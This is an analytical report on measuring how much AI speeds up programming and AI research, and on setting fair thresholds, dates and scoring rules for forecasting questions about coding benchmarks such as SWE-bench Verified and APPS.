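Even a perfect trial of coding tasks would measure the speedup on only part of a programmer's job. Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding and the other 24 on meetings, planning and reviews. If AI makes coding three times faster, the 16 hours shrink to 5.3 and the week's work takes 29.3 hours, which makes the whole job about 1.36 times faster.

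In general, if coding takes up a share *s* of the job and becomes *k* times faster, then:

Speedup of the whole job = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 40%, the result cannot exceed 1.67 even if coding takes no time, because the other 24 hours of work remain.

This formula assumes that the programmer's list of tasks stays the same, but people who can code faster may decide to write more code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though he agrees that it does not mean eight times as much research.

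A common economic model can produce such a figure. If coding has a 40% weight in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. This holds only if each added line is as useful as the existing ones. Kwa makes a similar assumption about quality, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

In METR's first trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they finished more slowly than they did without AI. Longer code can do the same job as shorter code, so the number of lines may rise without any gain for the project.

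### Records of developers' output

Counts of finished changes have a similar weakness, because a developer who splits one pull request into three triples the count without doing more work. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI raised lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests by 14% to 51%. They avoided this problem in their own trial by defining each task before randomly assigning it to a condition.

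Company records can cover many more people than a trial and show what happens after code is written. *Vibe Coding* reports that Faros AI, which analyzes data from companies' development tools, had a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. This suggests that some of the time saved in writing code is offset by extra work for reviewers and the people who fix faults. The comparison wasn't randomized, though, so other changes at these companies may have contributed.

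OpenAI publishes figures on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The October figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The two figures can't be compared directly because the first is per day worked and the second is per calendar day. Both add up the running time of agents working in parallel, and time spent on a failed experiment counts as much as time spent on a useful result.

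The number of experiments per active experimenter is a somewhat closer measure of research output. It reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers also had more computing power by then. More experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries, particularly if AI makes it easy to test poor ideas.

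### Asking workers about speed and value

Surveys can cover the whole job, including work that is hard to count. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked about both speed and value, because people may use AI for work they would not otherwise have considered worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard adds little value if it isn't important to the project.

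The median respondent to METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed from AI. For the value of their work, the median was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used. One asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. When asked about value at different dates, respondents gave a median of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

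METR has several reasons to distrust the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

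How much people would give up to keep AI tools may also indicate the tools' value. In one survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a similar question to 101 members of its research staff. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody in either survey had to give anything up, so the answers reflect people's confidence in the tools more than what the tools achieve.

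### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For 11 weeks, its researchers had access to internal benchmark scores, information about computing power and interviews with staff. Zvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

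This measures progress, so it also reflects changes unrelated to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this number very uncertain. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, suggests that Anthropic's models may have improved quickly partly because they were catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

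METR's final estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about 2 times as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate also depends on the choice of models and dates. It was about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's newest unreleased models, and Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. Infobae reports that METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

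Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called these reports very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls and interviews, people put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

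By the task-share formula, a factor of 12 would require AI to speed up at least 92% of a person's job if their mix of tasks stayed the same, because the remaining 8% would still take about a twelfth of the original time. More likely, many respondents were thinking of tasks they would not have attempted without AI.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of staff surveys, objecting to the sample size and to the questions' level of detail and framing. A forecast question on "AI uplift at Anthropic" could therefore resolve at about 2 or about 12 unless it specified whether to use the company's rate of progress or its employees' estimates.

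Outsiders can't check the assessment thoroughly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed on some points. The estimate of 1.9 is still better evidence than the staff's figure of 12, but less of the evidence behind it is public than for METR's trials, whose data anyone can download.

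### Success rates on laboratories' own tasks

OpenAI also reports how often its agents complete real research tasks without help, grouped by its estimate of how long a person would need. The first two rows in the table come from its November 2026 post. The other two are rough calculations that use the same kind of curve METR fits and place the tasks in each group at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
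|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam argues that data like these show AI to be far less capable in real work than benchmark horizons suggest. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. In his comparison, the 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

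Part of this gap comes from the prediction. For OpenAI, the predicted horizon is almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), but the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured on its original tasks was 3 hours 6 minutes. Using that measured value reduces the gap to a factor of about 12. This may understate the gap, because the measurement was for an Anthropic model from the spring and OpenAI's data are from October.

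The two sets of task lengths may also measure different things. METR's times come from people new to each task, who according to Naam may be up to ten times slower than an expert. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, that difference could explain most of the remaining gap. Naam also notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he criticizes, had anticipated that real work would be harder than benchmark tasks.

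There is still good reason to expect a gap after these corrections. METR's tasks must be ones that a program can score, whereas in-house tasks include work that only a researcher can judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

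Naam's other claim, that progress in real work is much slower than forecast, depends on the success rate he chose. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon barely grew between March and October, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from recent estimates from METR's benchmark. Both trends are based on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% values are particularly uncertain because they lie well below the shortest tasks in the table.

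OpenAI's success rate also depends on which tasks its researchers give to agents. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, even though the agents would be no better at either kind of task. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain some of the improvement.

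The bias could also go the other way, since researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them. The success rate could then stay flat even as the agents improve. Repeating a fixed set of in-house tasks with each new model would separate the two effects, but the tasks would gradually stop resembling the researchers' current work.

OpenAI's September and November figures also use different definitions of success. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* (2026) reports that in the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology. Someone who combined the two series could mistake this change in counting for a change in ability.

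## Setting thresholds and dates when a benchmark may saturate

Benchmark scores are easier to look up than measures of real work, but they go out of date sooner. A question about a benchmark needs a threshold that a capable system can reach legitimately and a closing date that comes before developers lose interest in the test. Many AI coding questions have lacked one or the other.

### Questions that outlived APPS

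APPS, the collection of programming problems used in Metaculus' oldest coding question, has three levels of difficulty: introductory, interview and competition. Metaculus has a separate question for each level, and all three count only a system's first answer to a problem.

| Level | What has to be forecast | Forecasters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Best accuracy, 2022 to 2025 | 43 | Due at the end of 2025, still unresolved in June 2026 |
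| Interview | Date of the "first general AI system", which needs 90% accuracy | About 1,800 | Median of April 2033 in February 2026 |
| Competition | Date when an AI solves over 80% | 141 | Median of May 2027 in October 2025 |

Metaculus plans to keep the competition question open until 20 June 2081. The copy beside RyanBeck's question shows the middle half of the forecast falling between September 2025 and February 2030. Forecasters therefore expected an answer within a decade, so the remaining 50 years serve little purpose.

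Performance on the interview problems is one of four conditions in a question about general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the Metaculus question, including its full criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a model car, do well on a large set of academic questions, and reach a "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90% on the interview problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test.

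Metaculus has since loosened the academic condition. The older text requires 75% accuracy in every subject as well as a 90% average, while the version saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026 requires only the average and keeps the APPS condition. The edit removed one way that benchmark errors could prevent the question from resolving positively. If 30% of the answers in one subject's key were wrong, no system could score 75% in that subject by answering correctly. The APPS condition could cause the same problem if more than 10% of the interview problems had faulty tests.

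Researchers still publish APPS results, but not in a form that helps much with these questions. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has separate entries for different parts of APPS and different ways of scoring them. The best result is 38% for "APPS Competition", 81.95% for "APPS Intermediate" and 2.64% for "APPS Interview". Another entry has 91.2% for "APPS" without naming a level. A reader might conclude from the 91.2% figure that a system had met the 90% condition, or search for "interview" and conclude from the 2.64% figure that AI could hardly solve these problems.

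This shortage of usable scores may be why Metaculus had not resolved the introductory question six months after its due date. It could also shift the answer to the competition question by years. If a model could already solve 80% of the problems in 2025 but nobody ran the test until 2028, the first published evidence would be three years late. The general AI question could resolve without anyone running APPS, because it also accepts a credible statement from developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The answer would then depend on people's judgement of the system.

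### Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified covered much shorter periods. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened in August 2024, and its title was later edited to specify the Verified set. It resolved to 12 June 2025. A companion question on 90% opened six weeks after the first. In February 2025, Metaculus also hosted a question for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team on the best score by the end of the year. AI Digest's survey item covered the same subject.

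| Forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a 75% score | 11 | 2 August 2025 | March 2025 to May 2026 | 12 June 2025 |
| Date of a 90% score | 13 | 21 September 2025 | March 2025 to July 2026 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Best score by the end of 2025, Harvard group | 10 | 94.2% | 90.5% to 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Best score by the end of 2025, AI Digest survey | Up to 421 | 88% | | 80.9% |

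The date forecasts did fairly well. The median date for reaching 75% was seven weeks too late, and the median for 90% was about half a year too early, but both actual dates fell within the middle half of the forecast. The Harvard group did worse because its range was both narrow and too high. The actual score was almost ten points below its lower quartile.

Sources disagree even on when scores reached 75%. OpenAI gives 74.9% as the best score six months before its February 2026 audit, but Metaculus had treated 75% as passed in June 2025. The difference seems to come from which systems each counted.

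Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how long the last gains would take. Their median dates for reaching 75% and 90% were only seven weeks apart, whereas the actual gap was about ten months. This is weak evidence on its own because the two groups were tiny and may not have forecast at the same time, but both forecasts for the end of 2025 were also too high.

Epoch AI reviewed the reasons that the survey's respondents gave. Some argued that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and that Verified had reached it with o3's reported 71.7%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that this score did not count because it came from the best of five attempts, and gives 62% as the top eligible score at the end of December 2024. Respondents who started from o3's score therefore started almost ten points too high. Others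 started too low, because the survey's reference figure was 55% until the organizers updated it several weeks after the launch.

### The rest of the AI 2025 survey

The survey's median forecasts for the other four benchmarks were all too low, though two were very close:

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
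| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores can go above 1, the level of a solution by human experts. Epoch AI calculates that the maximum average score is 1.82, based on the best possible result for each of the seven tasks. Some respondents predicted a higher score, probably because they had not considered that there was a maximum. The result of 1.13 is limited because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

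The largest miss was on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks. Many respondents forecast too little progress because they thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that would suggest a model was dangerous. This concern is reasonable when a question depends on published results.

The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 from there, and many respondents expected it only to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion.

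Results on the survey's other questions were mixed. Respondents gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its reported risk level for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three levels. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

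Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable on real-world effects. That conclusion depends partly on the scale used to measure errors. A percentage score can't go above 100, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, while a revenue forecast can be too low by any amount. Converting scores into odds, the number of successes per failure, can make the errors more comparable. A score of 88% means odds of 7.3 and a score of 80.9% means odds of 4.2, so the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high by a factor of 1.7. The Cybench forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8, a larger miss than the factor of 1.9 for revenue. The benchmark forecasts look less impressive on this scale, though the comparison is rough because odds and dollars are different quantities.

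### LiveCodeBench Pro and small test sets

Experts made a similar error when scores were still low. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems was 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%.

However, the set has only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, which means the experts missed by about three problems. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem independently, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The best of several such models would do so more often. Luck could therefore explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. Zheng and colleagues also keep adding problems to the benchmark, so a score from late 2026 might not cover the same 15 problems.

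### The usable ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

The usable ceiling of a benchmark matters more as scores get close to it. For SWE-bench Verified, it is possible to estimate the ceiling from the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit of 138. Suppose that all the other tasks are fair and that no capable, uncontaminated system can pass a faulty one. The ceiling is then:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Both assumptions could be wrong. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and any faults among them would lower the ceiling. On the other hand, OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves open the possibility that a good system would sometimes guess what the tests require. If it passes a share *q* of the faulty tasks, the ceiling becomes:

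(418 + 82*q*) / 500

With *q* at 25%, this is 87.7%, and with *q* at 50% it is 91.8%.

Epoch AI had earlier cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. It argued from this that faulty tasks probably weren't the reason the best score was only about 80% in 2025. It also noted that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks, or about 435. By OpenAI's count only 418 tasks are free of faults, so the models must have solved at least 17 or so faulty ones.

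A run of nearly equal scores is weak evidence that a benchmark has reached its limit. The audit makes it more plausible that the ceiling held scores down, since 80.9% is less than three points below 83.6%, and scores in early 2026 seemed to fit this explanation. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in a directory of AI tools, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% in early February and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% two weeks later. But in April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 93.9%. By mid-June, Digital Applied (2026) listed four Claude models above 84%, led by Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

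Scores above 84% are harder to interpret, because a model can reach them only by passing tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. OpenAI reports evidence that models exposed to the problems in training are more likely to pass such tasks, because they have information that the issue leaves out. Contamination therefore helps most on the tasks that separate 84% from 100%. On those tasks, it is also hardest to distinguish from skill at predicting what a project's developers would write.

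Anthropic tried to measure how memorization affected Mythos Preview's scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, describes an AI auditor that compared each patch with the original human fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious patches, using stricter and looser cut-offs for that probability. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at every cut-off.

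This is useful evidence that the model really is better, but it doesn't show that 93.9% is a fair measure of its ability. The auditor checks for signs such as copied code and distinctive comments, so it probably wouldn't flag a model that had memorized only the name of a required function and wrote the rest itself.

If a threshold is set above the ceiling, the answer depends mainly on this uncertainty. Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* requires a system to pass 488 of the 500 tasks. By OpenAI's count, that would include at least 70 of the 82 faulty tasks. Even if only 5% of the benchmark is faulty, the system would have to pass at least 13 of those 25 tasks. Forecasters therefore mostly have to predict how well models will guess or remember what unfair tests require.

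### Why scores slow down near the top

Progress on a benchmark usually looks slower near the top even if models keep improving at the same rate. A logistic curve shows why. Let *a* be a model's ability relative to the difficulty of the tasks and *c* the usable ceiling:

Score = *c* / (1 + e^(−*a*))

The table shows the scores for equal steps in ability, first with a ceiling of 100% and then with OpenAI's implied ceiling for Verified.

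| Ability | Score, ceiling 100% | Gain | Score, ceiling 83.6% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 41.8% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 61.1% | 19.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 73.6% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 79.6% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 82.1% | 2.5 |

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the first equal step in ability above 50% adds 23 points and the fourth adds three. Once a model gets most of the tasks right, only a few remain, and they are the hardest. Going from 75% to 90% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 75%. Forecasters who expected the score to rise from 75% to 90% in seven weeks were implicitly expecting ability to improve very fast.

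Forecasting with the curve requires converting each score *s* into ability, which is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) if the ceiling is 100%. The best score on Verified rose from 55% at the end of November 2024 to 80.9% a year later, so ability rose from 0.20 to 1.44. If ability kept rising by 1.24 a year, the best score would reach 90% in early July 2026 and 95% in February 2027.

Scores reached 90% in April 2026 and 95% in June. A straight line through the two earlier scores used for the logistic forecast would have been more accurate, predicting 90% around the end of March and 95% in early June. But that line also reaches 100% in August 2026, so it can't describe progress for long. The logistic forecast may have been too slow because ability grew faster in 2026, because contamination raised the scores, or both. It still represents more realistically how much improvement a high threshold requires, and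 a forecaster can allow for faster growth by raising the rate.

### Choosing the question's form, thresholds and length

Asking for a score or a date usually gives more information than asking about a single threshold. If AI Digest had asked only whether the best score would pass 85% in 2025, the answer would have been No whether the best score was 65% or 84%. By asking for the score, it learned that the median forecast was seven points too high.

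Date questions need to specify how they resolve if no system reaches the threshold. Manifold's market on the year in which a system will score 95% on Verified resolves as "Not Applicable" if none does so before 2033. At one point, its eight traders gave 82% to 2026. Because traders get their mana back if the market is annulled, the 82% is the probability of 2026 given that some system reaches 95% before 2033. A trader who thought there was a 50% chance that the ceiling made 95% impossible could have agreed with the 82% while putting the overall chance of a 95% score in 2026 at only 41%.

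A Manifold market on CodeContests, another old collection of contest problems, avoids this. *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* has an answer covering 2032 to "never", which traders gave 3%. Its creator also moved the closing date from 2050 to 2032, which is still late for a benchmark from the early 2020s.

Thresholds should stay below the lowest credible estimate of the usable ceiling. A quick way to start estimating that ceiling is to count the tasks that at least one model has solved, as Epoch AI did for Verified, and then have an engineer check a sample of the rest for faults. The check matters because the count can overestimate the ceiling if models have memorized answers and underestimate it if the remaining tasks are fair but very hard.

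Spacing thresholds by ability also helps. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of success double at each step from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the equivalent thresholds are 42%, 56%, 67% and 74%. If the thresholds instead rose in ten-point steps up to the ceiling, the last steps would require far more progress than the first.

Finally, a question should close while people are still likely to be using the benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one participant says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones might last a year or two. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting it 18 months later. If the best score on a new benchmark follows the logistic curve at Verified's 2025 rate of improvement, it would take roughly 22 months to rise from 30% to 80%.

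One-year questions therefore seem safer than questions that run for decades, and a platform can repeat them each year, with a new benchmark if necessary. Someone who needs a forecast for 2040 could ask about the outcome itself or add a successor clause. Short questions can fail too. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* had separate parts for four benchmarks up to September 2026, so when FrontierMath's hardest tier became unusable, Metaculus annulled that part and kept the other three for the 143 forecasters.

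## Rules for scaffolds, attempts and inference budgets

Even with a sensible threshold, a question can go wrong if its criteria don't specify which of a model's scores counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least three scores on SWE-bench Verified, according to Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page from a company that makes a coding agent:

| Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Standard scaffold | 69.8% |
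| Anthropic | Normal run | 77.2% |
| Anthropic | Parallel attempts | 82.0% |

Each score can be correct under its own conditions. If a question sets an 80% threshold, its answer depends on whether the third score counts.

### Several attempts at one task

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so its pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct) is 93.6%.

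Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger batch of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that a random choice of *k* includes a correct one is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If six of ten attempts are correct, 4 of the 120 sets of three contain no correct attempt, so the estimate for that problem is 96.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Papernotes' *Codex*, a set of notes on OpenAI's 2021 paper about its first Codex model, reports that the model solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt and roughly 70% with 100.

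If the model had had the same 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But attempts are correlated because they share the model's knowledge and its gaps, and an unfair test can reject every attempt. A model that always solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the rest half the time would average 60% with one attempt. With three attempts, it would solve 87.5% of those remaining tasks, giving a pass@3 of 75%, compared with 93.6% if every task had the same 60% chance on each attempt.

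A later model, codex-1, scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*. If each attempt independently had that chance of success on every task, eight attempts would solve 99.996% of the tasks. A participant in a forum debate gave the model's actual pass@8 as 83.86%, which would leave about one task in six unsolved after eight attempts.

A system can also make several attempts and submit only one. Pass@k gives credit if any attempt is correct, but this system has to pick out a correct attempt without seeing the hidden tests. In the example with independent attempts, a system that picks a correct patch 80% of the time when at least one exists would score 74.9%. Picking at random would leave the score at 60%.

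Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes running several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the repository's visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% and Claude Opus 4's from 72.5% to 79.4%.

### The model alone or any scaffold

A fixed scaffold makes models easier to compare because only the model changes. Allowing any scaffold better shows what a user could get from AI, since people rarely use a model without tools. The choice of scaffold can change scores substantially. State of AI describes a controlled study in which GLM-5.1 rose from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks when researchers changed its tools, context and feedback. Digital Applied reports that three agent systems using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro.

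If a question allows any scaffold, the score can rise without a new model. One trader on Manifold's market for SWE-bench Verified thought 75% might be possible with a couple of months of engineering on existing models. Forecasters would then have to predict the work of both scaffold builders and AI laboratories.

"Model alone" is hard to define for repository-level tasks, because a model needs some way to read and edit files. Metaculus asked for the best "unassisted" score on SWE-bench before 2025. "Unassisted" could mean that nobody tells the system which files to edit, that no person helps during a run, or that the model has no scaffold. The first is most likely, because early SWE-bench tests sometimes gave models the files that needed editing.

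The question resolved at 29.38%, slightly below the forecasters' median of 30.87%. That score is 674 of the full set's 2,294 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 300 or 500 gives the same percentage, so the score clearly comes from the full set. The meaning of "unassisted" isn't clear from the result.

### One attempt, selection or pass@k

Counting only one attempt is simple and easy to check. Allowing several attempts and choosing one without the hidden tests is closer to how a careful engineer works, who can also write several versions and keep the best. Pass@k is useful for finding out whether a model can ever solve a problem, but it overstates what a user would receive unless the user can test every answer.

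An argument over the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, turned partly on this choice. Its authors forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, without specifying how many attempts they could make. Critics and supporters later measured progress from different starting points:

| Method of counting | Score in April 2025 | Best score in summer 2025 | Share of the forecast gain achieved |
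|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | About 65% | About 75% | 50% |
| Parallel attempts with selection | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |
| The authors' own grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |

The forecast was wrong under every method, but the size of the error varied greatly. The leaderboard figures come from *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a forum post that concluded the scenario's timeline was unlikely to hold. A commenter there suggested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% with parallel attempts as an alternative starting point.

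The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its 72% may be o3's best-of-five score of 71.7%. If so, comparing it with a single-attempt score of 74.5% made progress look slower than it was. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey also lists 71.7% as the score after o3, although the survey's rule excluded that score.

The date was unclear too. One of the scenario's co-authors said in a comment that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, but agreed that the middle of the year was also a natural reading.

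In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that the scenario was only weeks behind schedule, because Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% with parallel attempts on 29 September. A commenter objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts it had used, so the run might have cost more than a human engineer. The scoring model that chose among attempts might also work poorly on projects outside the benchmark. The author replied that benchmarks measure capability rather than cost, and that a year earlier no amount of money would have bought that score.

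The reply makes sense if the forecast is about what AI can do at all, but cost matters more if it is about whether companies will use AI for engineering work. The forecast's wording leaves unclear which was meant. Pass@8 would have been the wrong measure in either case, because codex-1 could not have identified which of its eight patches was correct.

### A cap in money, tokens or time

Unless a question limits spending, a developer can raise a system's score by paying for more attempts. The creator of Manifold's question about Codeforces ratings limited AI systems to $80 of resources per contest to prevent "massive computations", which he compared to the work of a large team of people. Entrants had to be fully automated agents that read the problems and submitted solutions through the contest site's API.

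If a contest has eight problems, the cap allows $10 for each. OpenAI generated 1,162 candidate programs per problem when it estimated o3's rating, the best-known rating of the time. Generating that many for $10 would leave less than one cent per program, so the cap probably rules out OpenAI's method.

A money cap covers every kind of computation, but prices change. A run with the same model may cost $100 in January and $50 in June because the developer has cut its prices. The question writer should state which date's prices apply.

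Token caps are easier to check, and Epoch AI uses them on SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt can use up to two million tokens, plus 20 million cached tokens, which are stored from earlier steps and reread at a lower price. Models rarely reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop. But token prices vary widely between models. At launch, 100,000 output tokens cost $7.50 from Claude Opus 4 and $1.50 from Sonnet 4.

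Time limits suit contests because human contestants face them too. But they do little to limit spending, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model during a five-hour contest.

### Internet access and unreleased systems

Epoch AI blocks network access on SWE-bench because the human fix for every task is already online. Engineers use the internet at work, which is an argument for allowing access, but the engineer who first fixed each bug could not have looked up the fix, because nobody had written it yet.

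If a rule only requires normal product settings, what it allows can change while the question is open. When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, it had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) records that less than three weeks later, the company let users turn access on.

Including unreleased systems gives earlier information about the best models, but outsiders can't repeat the tests, and the released version may perform differently. OpenAI reported a score of 71.7% when it announced o3 and later reported 69.1%. The number of attempts may explain the difference.

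An estimate can state these conditions briefly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% time horizon for such tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March. The estimate covers only public models and assumes the AI's budget is roughly what a person would cost. METR's estimate for the best model at the time was about 12 hours, on a different mix of tasks and with its own limits on tokens and time.

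### Developers' claims and independent runs

Developers publish scores on release day and know how to get the best results from their models, but they also choose the test conditions. Digital Applied counted 100 models on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in June 2026, and only one score had been independently confirmed.

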